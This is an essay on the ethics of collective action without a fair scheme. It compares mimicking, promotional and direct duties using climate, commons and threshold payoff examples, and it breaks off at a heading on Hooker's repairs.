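# Creating a Collective Safety Scheme or Acting as If One Existed: What Agents Owe When No Fair Scheme Is in Place

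## What is the question, and what are the possible duties?

Many serious harms come from the combined conduct of large numbers of people, companies or states, none of which could cause or prevent the harm alone. A law, a treaty or some other collective scheme can prevent such a harm by assigning each agent a part. Moral and political philosophers ask what each agent ought to do while no fair scheme exists. Most of their work concerns climate change, but the problem is general and also appears in very small cases.

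In *Climate Change, Collective Responsibility and Individual Duties*, the political theorist Elizabeth Cripps imagines hundreds of people crowding onto a bridge that can hold only fifty. If the bridge collapses, it will injure children swimming below. Nobody is directing the crowd, and no single person can change the outcome by stepping off. But the danger would pass if enough people left, and it seems that together they ought to make that happen.

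That last thought describes a shared duty, one that falls on many agents together even if they are not yet organised to fulfil it. Cripps calls this a "weakly collective" duty and describes it, in *Individual Climate Justice Duties* (2020), as a duty to organise as necessary to achieve some collective result. "Weakly" refers to the looseness of the group, not the strength of the duty.

A crowd of strangers acquires such a duty only under certain conditions. Placani (2024), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, lists the conditions under which Cripps holds an unorganised group responsible for a serious harm. The members' actions together caused the harm, and the members foresaw this or should have. Each knew, or should have known, that enough others were acting in the same way to cause it. And each could have avoided contributing by taking on a burden smaller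 than the harm. A person belongs to the group once her contribution exceeds the level that would cause no harm if everyone kept to it. A shared duty can also fall on people who did not create the danger. Cripps's second case is a beach of uncoordinated holidaymakers who can save a drowning child only if most of them act together.

Philosophers disagree about whether a crowd can have a duty. Björnsson, in *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents*, points out that people often credit groups with obligations that no member could discharge alone, as when they think that divorced parents ought to have kept up a reasonable relationship. Schwenkenbecher (2021), in *Joint Oughts and the Agency Principle*, treats a jointly held obligation as distinct from the members' individual obligations to contribute, and as their source. Stephanie Collins disagrees.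 On her view, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Group Duties* explains, the strangers on the beach each have an individual duty to respond to one another, with a view to saving the child or forming a group that can. On either account each person has something to do, and the practical question is what each should do.

### Three candidate duties

Cripps distinguishes three answers.

- A mimicking duty is a duty to do what a fair scheme would have required of one, although no scheme exists. On the bridge this usually means stepping off. In the climate case it means cutting one's own emissions.
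- A promotional duty is a duty to help bring a collective scheme about. On the bridge it means getting people's attention and starting an orderly exit. In the climate case it covers voting, campaigning and other ways of pressing for collective action.
- A direct duty is a duty to reduce the harm or help its victims, either oneself or with a few like-minded others. Someone might leave the crowd to its own devices and run down to get the children out of the water.

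What a mimicking duty requires depends on what the fair scheme would be, which is less obvious than it seems. A fair scheme for the bridge would let fifty people stay, perhaps by lot or by turns, so it would not require everyone to leave. A single act can also both mimic a fair scheme and promote one. A person who gives up flying does what a fair scheme might have required of her, and if her example persuades others to support a carbon tax, she has also promoted a scheme.

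### What "primary" means

These duties need ranking because not everyone has the time and money for all of them. Cripps gives two examples of people who must choose in a summary, written for the University of Edinburgh, of her 2013 book *Climate Change and the Moral Agent*. One could fly to an international summit to protest against governments' failure to curb emissions (promoting) or stay at home and avoid the flight's emissions (mimicking). Another could give money to the victims of a tsunami in Bangladesh (helping directly) or to an activist organisation such as Greenpeace (promoting).

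An agent's primary duty is the one that takes priority when they cannot fulfil all their duties. It need not be their only duty or the first one they fulfil. Cripps argues that promotional duties are primary and that direct duties supplement them. Baylor Johnson defended a similar view in 2003. Kahn (2023) likewise holds that when uncoordinated actions risk significant harm, individuals primarily have "collectivization" duties, which require them to act with the aim of effective governance of the problem.

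Placani accepts most of Cripps's account of the group but ranks the duties in the opposite order. In her main example, ten strangers in a subway car each hold a strap, and a hidden mechanism uses their combined pull to tighten a rope around an innocent person's neck. No single pull makes a discernible difference. Placani argues that once the passengers understand what is happening, each should let go, because the duty not to take part in harming is more stringent than the duty to organise others. She also reworks a case of Cripps's in which bystanders watch a broken dam flood a populated valley. Cripps thinks they should repair the dam together before they try to rescue victims one at a time. Placani replies that emitters are like bystanders who are also pulling the dam apart, and who should first stop doing so.

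The subway case shows that letting go matters, but it is a poor test of priority in Cripps's sense because a passenger can let go and shout to the others at the same time. The two duties would conflict only if, say, she could reach the emergency cord by hanging on to her strap a little longer. Anyone who thinks she should hang on, as many people would, is treating the duty to stop the harm as weightier than the duty to have no part in it.

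### When a scheme already works

The duty is easier to identify when a fair and effective scheme already exists. Cripps treats it as obvious that each person should then play her part. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended this duty in 1955, arguing that when people restrict their own liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to the same restraint from those who have benefited. John Rawls later confined the principle to just institutions whose benefits a person has voluntarily accepted. Robert Nozick attacked Hart's version with the example of a gang that throws books into people's houses and then demands payment.

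Defenders of Hart answer with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes. Tigers threaten a village, and the villagers propose to gather wood for a fence. Nobody inside the fence could decline its protection, the benefit to each far outweighs the work, and a villager who refuses to carry any wood seems to treat the others unfairly. But the complaint against him depends on the others' willingness to build. If nobody else is gathering wood, a villager who leaves one log at the edge of the forest has done what a fair scheme would have required of him, but the log does not protect anyone from the tigers.

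### Ten actors and a safety measure

A numerical example makes the difference between such cases exact. Each of ten actors, who might be people, firms or states, can take a safety measure that lowers its own payoff by 6. In the additive version, each measure taken raises every actor's payoff by 1, including the taker's. In the threshold version, every actor's payoff rises by 10 if at least eight actors take the measure, whether or not that actor took it, and nobody benefits if fewer do. The table gives one actor's net payoff, depending on how many of the other nine take the measure.

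| Others who take it | Additive: takes it | Additive: does not | Threshold: takes it | Threshold: does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 10 |

In both versions, each of the ten ends up 4 better off if all take the measure than if none does, but the obstacles to all ten taking it differ.

The additive version is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everybody does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives three conditions for larger groups, drawn from the work of Per Molander, and the additive version meets them all. Each extra measure makes every other actor better off, here by 1. Not taking the measure is always better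 for an actor than taking it, here by 5. Each extra measure also raises the group's total, here by 4, since it produces 10 and costs 6. Even an actor who is told that the other nine will take the measure would still gain 5 by holding back, so a scheme for this version has to alter the pay-offs, for example with fines, or rely on motives other than self-interest.

In the threshold version, an actor's best choice can depend entirely on what it knows others will do. An actor sure that exactly seven others will take the measure gains 4 by joining them and nothing by staying out. An actor that expects fewer than seven to take it would expect to lose 6 by joining. This is an assurance problem, in which agents would do their part if they were confident that enough others would do theirs, but hold back because they are not. The standard illustration is the stag hunt, which goes back to a passage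 in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers half a stag to a hare and a hare to nothing, so each should hunt the stag if and only if the other will. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that some writers call such games "assurance" games for this reason.

In the threshold version, self-interested actors who can only guess what the others will do will rarely be confident enough to take the measure. An actor who takes it loses 6 for certain and gains 10 by doing so only if exactly seven others take it, so the actor must think the chance of that is above 60 per cent. If the other nine decide independently and are equally likely to take part, that chance is never more than about 31 per cent, so the actors need to talk to one another or see what others do.

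Assurance alone does not settle the matter either. The threshold version has two kinds of equilibrium, outcomes in which no actor would gain by changing only its own choice. In one, nobody takes the measure. In the other, exactly eight actors take it and gain 4 each, while the other two gain 10 each. Universal action is not an equilibrium, because any one of the ten could drop out and keep the benefit. There are 45 ways to choose the eight, and every actor would rather be one of the two that don't take the measure. If all ten shared the cost of eight measures equally, each would contribute 4.8 and gain 5.2, which is better for everyone than ten separate measures. Where actors cannot divide the cost, a fair scheme might draw lots, or have all ten take the measure and accept that two of the measures are wasted.

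The two idle actors are free riding because they benefit from others' contributions while withholding their own. Free riding is also possible in the additive version. If seven actors take the measure, each of them comes out 1 ahead and each of the other three gains 7. When nobody takes it, every actor has the free rider's incentive, and the group has what economists call a free rider problem, but no actor is taking advantage of another's effort. So the moral objection to free riding, which supports complying with a working scheme, does not apply to an actor that holds back when everyone else does.

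The tragedy of the commons, a phrase the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968, is a related problem about a shared resource. Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and each can add an animal that brings its owner a benefit of 6 but reduces the grazing for all ten, a loss of 1 each. The owner still gains 5, so each herder adds an animal, and all ten end up 4 worse off. This is the additive version again, with keeping the animal off the pasture as the safety measure. Real pastures can usually feed some animals without damage, so keeping every animal off is seldom the best outcome for the herders.

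The example is in one respect more favorable than the situation it represents, because the ten actors protect themselves, whereas the people on Cripps's bridge endanger children below. *The Free Rider Problem* makes the same point about the climate. Nations that last for centuries would all gain from restraint, but rich people who are old today leave most of the harm from their emissions to the young and the future poor. If the ten measures benefited only outsiders, each actor would lose 6 when all of them acted, and none would have a self-interested reason to want a scheme.

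The two versions differ most in what one actor can achieve alone. In the additive version, a lone taker loses 5 and the other nine gain 9 between them, so unilateral restraint does some good, and the same amount however many others join in. Here one act fulfils both a mimicking duty and a direct duty. In the threshold version, a lone taker loses 6 and nobody gains anything. Even seven takers would lose 42 between them without benefiting anyone. A lone actor can therefore mimic a fair scheme perfectly without protecting anyone, and to do any good it has to find seven partners or help the victims by some other means.

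Which duty is primary matters when an actor cannot fulfil both. Suppose an actor can spend 6 on the measure or on campaigning for a scheme under which all ten take it, but cannot do both now. The scheme would leave the group 40 better off in total. In the additive version, the measure is certain to produce a benefit of 10, so campaigning has the higher expected benefit only if it raises the chance of the scheme by more than 25 percentage points. In the threshold version, any increase in that chance is enough. This comparison counts only total benefit, and someone who shares Placani's view of harm would object that an actor may not go on endangering people for the sake of a better total.

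## Is restraint pointless without an agreement?

Johnson (2003) argues in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons* that each user of an overused resource has a duty to work towards a collective scheme and to obey it once it exists. He rejects the mimicking duty, which many people accept and which he calls the standard answer. Under that duty, each user should cut back to the level that would be sustainable if everyone did the same, whatever the others actually do. Johnson regards an isolated cut as a fruitless sacrifice.

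### The argument from fruitless sacrifice

His model is Hardin's pasture, where X animals graze. A herder who adds an animal gains 1 and loses only 1/X, because everyone shares the damage to the grass. A herder who removes an animal loses 1 and gets back 1/X, which is 0.01 if the pasture has 100 animals.

Johnson treats the tragedy of the commons as a game with three rules. The players care only about what they get from the commons. They can communicate only through how much they use it. The pasture is shared but the herds are private, so another herder's animals can eat any grass that one herder saves. Players who follow these rules will ruin the pasture. Real communities often avoid this because people have other motives and, more importantly, because they can talk and agree on limits, monitoring and penalties.

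The argument then runs as follows.

1. No one person's use of the commons is large enough to damage it. The harm comes only from the total.
2. So the only reason for a user to cut back alone is to help avert the tragedy.
3. A lone cut has no reasonable prospect of doing that. It is costly, others can take what the user saves, and every other user can see this and will be slow to follow.
4. Nobody has a moral reason to make a sacrifice that cannot achieve its purpose, so nobody has a duty of unilateral restraint.
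5. People do have a general duty to promote the common good, and a collective scheme has a real chance of protecting the commons, because it changes everyone's incentives and assures each user that others will cut back too.
6. So each user has a duty to work for such a scheme, and to comply once it is in place.

Johnson calls the duty to work for a scheme "imperfect", Kant's term for a duty that does not specify how much one must do. (Kahn derives a similar duty from a principle of precaution.) The duty to comply with one is stricter and holds even when compliance is burdensome and some others cheat.

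The first step is hard to reconcile with the payoffs. If removing an animal returns 1/X to its owner, it also returns something to the other herders, so each animal does a little damage. Removal would be fruitless under the rule that others can take what one user saves, because a neighbour would add an animal and leave the pasture no better off. But Johnson concedes that this rule often fails outside the pasture. His example is carbon dioxide, where one person emitting less gives nobody else an incentive to emit more. (This is not quite exact, since lower demand for fuel might make it slightly cheaper.) So in the case that most interests him, the argument depends instead on the claims that too few people will follow and that a small cut does no good by itself.

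### Pebbles on a pile

An argument that excuses people because others will do the harm anyway may excuse too much. Johnson argues that a murderer must not kill even though he can't prevent other people's murders, because each murder has its own victim and his restraint would save that victim. A poisoner who gives a long series of small doses, each harmless alone, must also stop, because he controls all the doses and can be sure of preventing the death.

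In the difficult case, many people each throw a pebble onto a pile that is crushing an innocent person. No single pebble harms the victim, and nobody can save him just by not throwing. The case looks just like the commons, yet almost everyone would say it is wrong to throw.

Johnson replies that a typical commons has three features that the pebble case may lack.

- *Restraint is costly.* If keeping one's pebble costs nothing, throwing it is clearly wrong. If a dictator will imprison or kill those who refuse, or harm their families, Johnson would admire a refusal but would tend to excuse those who threw. He concludes that cost weakens the duty without removing it.
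- *Others take up what one gives up.* Suppose the dictator pays for every pebble, so that someone else picks up and throws any that a conscientious person drops. Johnson thinks this matters little, because greed is no excuse, though he sympathises with people who need the money to live.
- *There is no agreement against contributing.* This is the feature that he says does the "heavy lifting". People already agree that one should not contribute to an innocent person's death, and widely accepted moral beliefs work as collective agreements. When a resource comes under strain for the first time, no such agreement yet covers its use.

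The last claim does not fit the rest of the argument. Johnson thinks an agreement matters because it gives restraint a chance of success. The shared belief that killing is wrong gives restraint no chance of saving the person under the pebbles, since the others are throwing anyway. Johnson himself distinguishes breaking a functioning agreement from refusing to act alone, and the agreement in the pebble case has stopped functioning. By his reasoning, the thrower should be free to throw. If throwing is still wrong, people have some reason not to contribute to a death besides the hope of preventing it, and step 2 is false. Placani builds on a reason of this kind when she holds emitters responsible for emissions they could have avoided without an unreasonable burden on themselves.

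In a town where stoning is an accepted custom, people have no agreement against throwing pebbles, but a resident who understood what the pebbles were doing would surely still have a duty not to throw them. The agreement that Johnson describes is also very general. If it forbids contributing to the harm of innocent people, it already covers emissions once people know what emissions do. He can say, correctly, that most people had not accepted this in 2003, but that excuse is based on ignorance and weakens as people learn more.

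Who suffers may better explain the difference. Hardin's herders damage a pasture they all use, so each is both a culprit and a victim, whereas the person under the pebbles is only a victim. If that is what makes throwing the pebbles wrong, then Cripps's bridge and much of climate change are closer to the pebbles than to the pasture.

### Voluntary cuts and very large users

Johnson thinks voluntary cuts are permissible and perhaps praiseworthy, so long as they do not seriously deprive the person or her dependants and do not replace organising. He gives three reasons for making them. They can make people feel better and so help them persevere with political work. They can be a form of "pioneering", in which people who live without cars learn where a town most needs buses, and people who live in solar houses find out whether the designs work. They can also help an organiser, because many people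 think it hypocritical to demand a change that one has not made oneself. Marion Hourdequin, who later debated the question with Johnson, thinks integrity requires more than this.

He also excludes from his argument anyone whose own use is great enough to damage the commons whatever others do. The argument therefore does not excuse a sufficiently large company or state. He says we cannot expect ordinary companies to adopt costly protections that would put them at a disadvantage against their competitors, but that those that actively oppose a rule binding on all of them deserve condemnation.

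### The Sunday drive

Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, reaches a similar conclusion without a model of a commons. He surveys the moral principles that might oblige individuals to cut their emissions and finds none he can defend. His test case is driving a gas-guzzling SUV on a sunny Sunday just for fun.

Sinnott-Armstrong's argument that the drive harms nobody amounts to a defence of Johnson's first step. Global warming will happen without the drive, and the drive alone would not produce it, so the drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. He accepts that some such acts do cause harm. In an example from *It's Not My Fault*, five people are pushing a car off a cliff with someone inside, three would be enough, and a sixth joins in. He counts the sixth person as a cause of the death because that person intends harm and is doing something unusual. A Sunday driver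 intends no harm, and driving is very common. Nobody could trace a storm or a drought to the drive, which he compares to pouring a quart of water into a river that is about to flood after torrential rain.

Like Johnson, he thinks individuals have political duties and should press governments to act. He thinks it is better to enjoy the drive while working to make such drives illegal than to stay at home and do nothing else. He allows that staying at home might be morally better than driving, but denies that anyone is obliged to do so.

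The two tests he uses to separate the driver from the sixth pusher are weak. Someone who helped push for the exercise, knowing that a person was in the car, would be no less responsible for the death. Skjerve and Lavik (2019) point out in *Don't Join the Joyride* that an act being common is a poor excuse for it, and give the example of support for slavery in the American South. Without these tests, it is hard to say that the sixth pusher does harm and the driver does not.

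Skjerve and Lavik also distinguish several ways a small act can relate to a large harm. The act may have a tiny effect. It may come when the harm is already certain, as when a passenger keeps eating peanuts near a man already having a severe allergic reaction to nuts. Or the harm may occur only when enough people act, as when too many parents refuse the measles vaccine and a town loses its herd immunity. They deny that climate change is like the peanut case, because nobody knows that its worst effects are now inevitable. So a single drive either has a small effect or has some chance of helping to cross a threshold.

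### Small chances of large effects

An act that will probably make no difference may still have a considerable expected effect, which is the sum of its possible effects, each multiplied by its probability. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, uses this idea to answer the "no difference" objection. In one of his examples, a shopper buys a factory-farmed chicken from a shop that orders another crate of 25 whenever it has sold 25. Her purchase will probably not change the shop's orders, but it has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so its expected effect is one chicken. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell explains in *consequentialism and individual impact* (2011) that the result is the same for any crate size, since a 1/N chance of an effect of size N always comes to one.

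Avram Hiller applied the same reasoning to the Sunday drive in 2011. John Nolt had estimated that an average American's lifetime emissions cause the serious suffering or death of one or two people. Hiller divided this harm among the activities that produce the emissions and concluded that a Sunday drive is morally equivalent to ruining someone's afternoon.

Broome (2019) argues in *Against Denialism* that the atmosphere is chaotic, so very small changes in its present state lead to very different states later. A drive today will therefore alter where typhoons form in a few decades and who catches cholera. Some people will die as a result, and others will be saved. As Bakshi (2023) reconstructs the argument in *Against Broome’s “Against Denialism”*, these good and bad effects are about equally likely, so chaos alone is no reason to stay at home. The reason to stay at home is that more carbon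 dioxide does more harm on average. Economists call the expected damage from each additional tonne the social cost of carbon, and the drive is responsible for a small amount of that damage.

The harm from one person's emissions is not trivial over a lifetime. Broome (2021), in *How much harm does each of us do?*, tentatively estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world responds very weakly to climate change, and by about half a year if it responds moderately strongly. If these totals are for a lifetime's emissions, spread over eighty years, each day's emissions shorten other people's lives by about two hours in the first case and nine minutes in the second.

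Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What’s Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, reject this calculation. They argue that a further act should be assessed by the difference it makes, not by an average share of what all the acts do together. They also argue that the harms of climate change are emergent, meaning that they belong to the whole and not to its parts. Oil is slimy and yellowish, for example, but a single molecule of it is neither. Oil also makes an engine less likely to fail, but they find it implausible that each molecule reduces the risk by one part in 10²⁵. They think it is just as misleading to say that individual molecules of greenhouse gas increase climate harms.

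Chappell answers them in *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020). If a device puts oil into the engine one molecule at a time, the engine fails with very little oil and runs with enough, so at some point one more molecule makes the difference. If the outcome is a matter of chance, some molecules must raise the chance that the engine runs. Early molecules may do much less than the average, but then later ones do more. He borrows an example from chemistry, where it takes at least 275 water molecules to form the crystal structure of ice, so the 275th can make the difference between ice and no ice.

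Chappell is right about this. Emergence explains why a single molecule on its own would be harmless, which nobody disputes, but it does not follow that adding to an already large stock is harmless. This holds even if "global warming" is a vague term like "heap", and no single emission makes it apply, just as no single grain of sand turns a collection into a heap. The people who suffer from climate change suffer from heat and water, and quantities such as the depth of a flood are not vague.

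Bakshi has two other objections to Broome, and neither succeeds. The first is that breathing also puts carbon dioxide into the air, so Broome's argument seems to require people to skip a breath when they easily can. But the carbon in a breath came recently from plants, which take about as much back, so breathing adds almost nothing to the total on which the average harm depends. Bakshi says Broome cannot give this reply, but expected harm depends on exactly such facts. The second objection is that staying at home also disturbs the atmosphere, so the argument seems to make it wrong both to drive and not to drive. Staying at home does change the weather as unpredictably as driving does, but it adds less carbon.

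Another worry is that the argument demands too much, because even cooking a meal does some expected harm. Skjerve and Lavik report this objection from Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong and reply that a small harm counts against an act but must be weighed against the act's benefits. The benefits of a hot dinner may easily justify its emissions, while a joyride is easier to replace, for instance with a walk.

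### How likely is one actor to be decisive?

Inferring a fair-sized individual effect from a large collective one needs care, and Budolfson (2018) disputes the inference in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. A shop that throws away unsold meat, or a supplier with plenty in stock, may absorb a lost sale without ordering less. The shopper's chance of affecting an order may then be far below 1 in N.

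In the threshold version of the ten-actor example, each actor's measure costs it 6, and if at least eight act, each of the ten gains 10, for a total of 100. One actor is decisive only if exactly seven of the other nine act. If each acts independently with probability *p*, the chance of that is 36 × *p*⁷ × (1 − *p*)², since there are 36 ways to choose seven out of nine. The expected total benefit of one actor's measure is 100 times that chance.

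| Probability that each other actor acts | Chance of being decisive | Expected total benefit | Benefit minus cost of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 0.03 | −5.97 |
| 0.4 | 2.1% | 2.1 | −3.9 |
| 0.5 | 7.0% | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 30.2% | 30.2 | 24.2 |
| 0.95 | 6.3% | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.3% | 0.3 | −5.7 |

If each of the others has a 0.5 probability of acting, an actor will make no difference 93 per cent of the time, but the expected benefit of its measure still slightly exceeds the cost. At 0.2 the measure is almost worthless. The benefit exceeds the cost only when the probability is between about 0.48 and 0.95. Above that range, the actor can count on the others and has little to add. These are benefits to the whole group, and the actor itself receives only a tenth of them.

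Kagan's simple sum is correct here for an actor who has no idea what the others will do. If the number of others who act is equally likely to be anything from zero to nine, the chance that exactly seven act is one in ten, and the expected benefit is 10, which is 100 divided by the number of actors. Real actors usually know more. Johnson's herders have good reason to think that few will follow them, and for an actor in that position the table supports Johnson. He reasons about wagers in the same way, observing that a bet with a fixed prize makes more sense as the odds improve or the stake falls. But he wrongly treats a low probability as decisive. Whether restraint is worthwhile depends on how low the probability is, how much is at stake and how much the actor gives up.

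None of this matters in the additive version, where restraint does the same good whatever the others do and so is never fruitless.

Voiron and Puumala (2025), in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, consider it unsettled whether individual emissions make an expected moral difference, but think the belief that they make none is widespread. They doubt that refuting this belief would change much, because people who think their emissions matter often go on emitting anyway. They suggest that someone who judges acts purely by their consequences might do best to promote a rule such as "minimise your emissions whether or not it makes a difference" while secretly not believing it, though they admit that this secrecy has drawbacks.

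In a threshold case, the belief that restraint is pointless can be self-fulfilling. If the other actors come to believe it, and the probability that each will show restraint falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the chance that any given actor's restraint is decisive drops from 7 per cent to 0.03 per cent. Up to a point, an actor who persuades the others that the threshold is within reach makes everyone's restraint more valuable.

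### Helping without making a difference

The replies so far accept that an act's effects count for or against it only if the act has some chance of making a difference. Julia Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, denies this, arguing that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if it will not make a difference to whether the outcome occurs. Some causal contributions are superfluous and so do not help. Roughly, a contribution helps if, when the agent makes it, the outcome could still fail to occur because too few people contribute.

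In the threshold example, suppose that all ten actors take the measure. Each can truly say afterwards that the group would have reached eight without its contribution. But if none of them could be sure of this beforehand, each helped. If instead three actors have irrevocably refused, at most seven can act, so the group cannot reach the threshold and one more measure is superfluous. Nefsky can therefore agree with Johnson that restraint is sometimes pointless, but not that it is pointless whenever one person's share is too small to matter.

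Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* examines this solution. The main difficulty is that if the victims will be exactly as badly off whether or not one helps, it is unclear why their suffering is a reason to help. Nefsky's account also leaves open how strong the reason is. At a probability of 0.2, an actor who takes the measure may be helping, since success is still possible, but someone with 6 to spend could very likely do more good with it elsewhere.

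*Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, a recent article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, discusses harms that have no sharp threshold, where there may be no fact about whether one contribution plays any causal role. It argues that we have a reason not to make a harm "more secure", or roughly, harder for other changes to prevent. This would also explain what is wrong with adding a pebble to a pile that is already fatal. The pebble does not change whether the victim dies, but a rescuer would have one more to remove.

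### Does the objection also defeat campaigning and voting?

Johnson and Sinnott-Armstrong both say that people need not restrain themselves but should take part in politics. But one letter to a politician rarely changes a policy, and one vote hardly ever decides an election. Teaching notes on *It's Not My Fault* raise the worry that if green living is optional because it does no good, green politics must be optional too. Budolfson likewise lists voting among the acts that seem to make no difference.

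Johnson says that voting has a point because it is part of a collective effort, whereas a lone cut in emissions is too small to matter. This isn't enough to distinguish the two. A vote in a landslide changes the result no more than a lone cut changes the climate, and arguably less, since the cut leaves slightly less gas in the air. And if being part of a collective effort gives an act its point, then cutting emissions along with millions of others has a point too.

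Johnson has a better case for organising. He admits that organisers may fail, and that organising brings a temptation like the one it is supposed to overcome, since everyone would like to leave the work to somebody else. But he thinks it escapes the two worst features of the commons. Nobody can use up what an organiser achieves, as a neighbour's animals can eat the grass one herder has saved. And while a herder who merely removes an animal tells the others very little, an organiser can communicate in every available way, by warning others, appealing to their interests and consciences, and proposing rules and penalties.

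These points show that other people's choices will not systematically undo an organiser's work, but most people still have only a small chance of making a difference by organising. The reasoning about small chances that Kagan and Broome use to defend restraint can also justify the effort of organising. Anyone who accepts that reasoning for campaigning has to accept it for restraint as well, and then has to compare the two by their expected results.

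Campaigning is often the better choice, because a scheme changes what everyone does. Take again the actor who can spend 6 either on the measure or on campaigning for a scheme, this time in a threshold case where the others may act anyway. If each of the other nine acts with probability 0.5 when there is no scheme, they will spend 27 on average for a 2 per cent chance of reaching eight, an expected total of about −25. The scheme would produce 40, which is 65 better. Taking the measure is worth 7, so campaigning is better only if it raises the chance of the scheme by more than about 11 percentage points, which is a large effect for one campaigner to have. If the others act with probability 0.2, an increase of 0.06 percentage points is enough.

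## Should an agent follow the rule that would be best if everyone followed it?

Kagan and Broome defend restraint by its likely effects. A universalisation argument instead assesses an act by imagining that everyone does it. Nobody would want everyone to stay on the bridge or to keep emitting, so perhaps nobody may do either, whatever others do. If this argument works, it supports a mimicking duty wherever a scheme is missing, even where one agent's restraint has no effect. Its two main sources are Kant's ethics and rule consequentialism.

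### Kant's tests

Immanuel Kant's formula of universal law forbids people to act on a maxim, the principle behind an act, unless they could also will it as a universal law. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, makes this practical by asking whether everyone could use the same action to achieve the same purpose. A man who borrows money with a false promise to repay it fails this test. If everyone who needed cash made such promises, lenders would stop believing them and the method would no longer work.

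A free rider's maxim fails for the same reason. In the ten-actor example, an actor that skips the safety measure to benefit from the others' measures without sharing the burden would gain nothing if all ten did the same. But an actor might instead act on the maxim of taking the measure if enough others will, and otherwise avoiding the burden. All ten could act on that maxim without defeating its purpose. So the formula of universal law rules out exploiting other people's restraint, but it does not clearly require restraint when too few others will join in.

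Kant's kingdom of ends is a better basis for a mimicking duty. It is an ideal community whose members treat one another as ends in themselves, never merely as tools, and make its laws together. As a test of conduct, it permits only what a member could do. Korsgaard takes this to exclude all coercion and deception, because the victims have no chance to consent. She reads Kant as wanting people to act as if they already lived in the kingdom of ends, even where the results might be disastrous.

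Kant had two reasons for being so strict. He thought each person answers for her own choices, so if she acts as she ought, the harm that others do is not her responsibility. He also thought good people need grounds to hope that their efforts are not wasted, and he found them in faith in God, who might have arranged nature so that moral acts help bring about the kingdom in ways nobody can see. Someone who does not share this faith has no assurance that acting alone will achieve anything.

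### The code with the best results

Consequentialists hold that morality is ultimately about producing good outcomes. An act consequentialist assesses each act by its own results, while a rule consequentialist assesses rules by their results and then assesses acts by those rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes an early statement of the second view by George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that the rule aims at the good of mankind but "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule."

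In Brad Hooker's version, the most discussed recent one, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected results if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation accepted it. The effort of teaching a code counts against it, so the best code cannot be very complicated.

A code that limits emissions would presumably do much better than one that does not. If so, each person should limit her own emissions even if others do not. Hooker's theory can therefore support a mimicking duty whether or not one person's cut makes a difference.

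### The ideal-world objection

The standard objection is that a rule can be excellent when everyone follows it but harmful when few do. Suppose the best rule for states is to keep no weapons. If every state followed it, none could invade another, and all would save the cost of their armies. Now suppose one state scraps its army, and a neighbour that wants its land stays armed and invades. The people of the disarmed state are worse off than if no state had followed the rule, and other small countries nearby may have lost an ally.

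Kugelberg and Stemplowska's *Partial Compliance Theory* explains the general point with an example adapted from David Estlund. A patient in pain can take pill A, which stops the pain but causes nausea that is even worse. Pill B stops the nausea. The best treatment is both pills, but if the pharmacy has run out of B, the patient should not take A. Carrying out only part of the best plan may be worse than carrying out none of it, which economists call the problem of the second best. In the disarmament case, one state's disarmament is like taking pill A, and its neighbour's is like taking pill B.

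Following a rule alone does not always make things worse. A lone safety measure does some good in the additive version of the ten-actor example and is wasted in the threshold version, whereas disarming alone exposes people to a new danger. Emissions cuts are mostly like the additive version, so the objection is weakest in the case that philosophers discuss most. But anyone who bases a mimicking duty only on universalisation must apply it in the additive, threshold and disarmament cases alike.

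### Korsgaard on dealing with evil

Kant held that one must not lie even to a murderer who comes to the door and asks whether his intended victim is at home. Korsgaard argues that Kant's formula of universal law permits this lie, while his ideal of the kingdom of ends forbids it, as it forbids every lie. The formula permits it because the murderer assumes that the householder does not know about the planned murder, so the lie would deceive him even if everyone in the householder's position told it.

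She proposes a two-level theory. In ordinary life people should live up to the kingdom of ends. Where doing so would make them tools of evil, the kingdom of ends becomes a goal to work towards, and the formula of universal law sets a limit they may never cross. She points out that Kant reasoned similarly about war. He treated peace as a distant goal that should guide conduct even during a war, but he did not think this ideal obliges a nation to make itself an easy victim. On this view the threatened state may keep its army.

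The repair has several problems. It requires giving up Kant's belief that his formulas are equivalent. Its lower level may not permit the lie either, since *Kantian Maxims and Lying* argues that the formula of universal law also forbids it. Agents must also judge when circumstances are bad enough to suspend the ideal. That is easy with a murderer at the door, but the absent partners in a collective scheme are often not evil. They may be states that would gladly cut their emissions if they trusted the others to do the same, and it is unclear whether Korsgaard's exception covers them.

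The main drawback of the repair is that it abandons the mimicking duty in the cases where the duty is most in doubt. Once the ideal is a goal, an agent has a promotional duty to create the conditions in which people can live by it. The ideal can still help the agent choose the means. Korsgaard prefers civil disobedience to violence partly because civil disobedience expresses the democratic principles of the society it aims to create. But as Kugelberg and Stemplowska reply, people can recognise such values without working out what everyone would do in a fully compliant world.

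### Hooker's repairs

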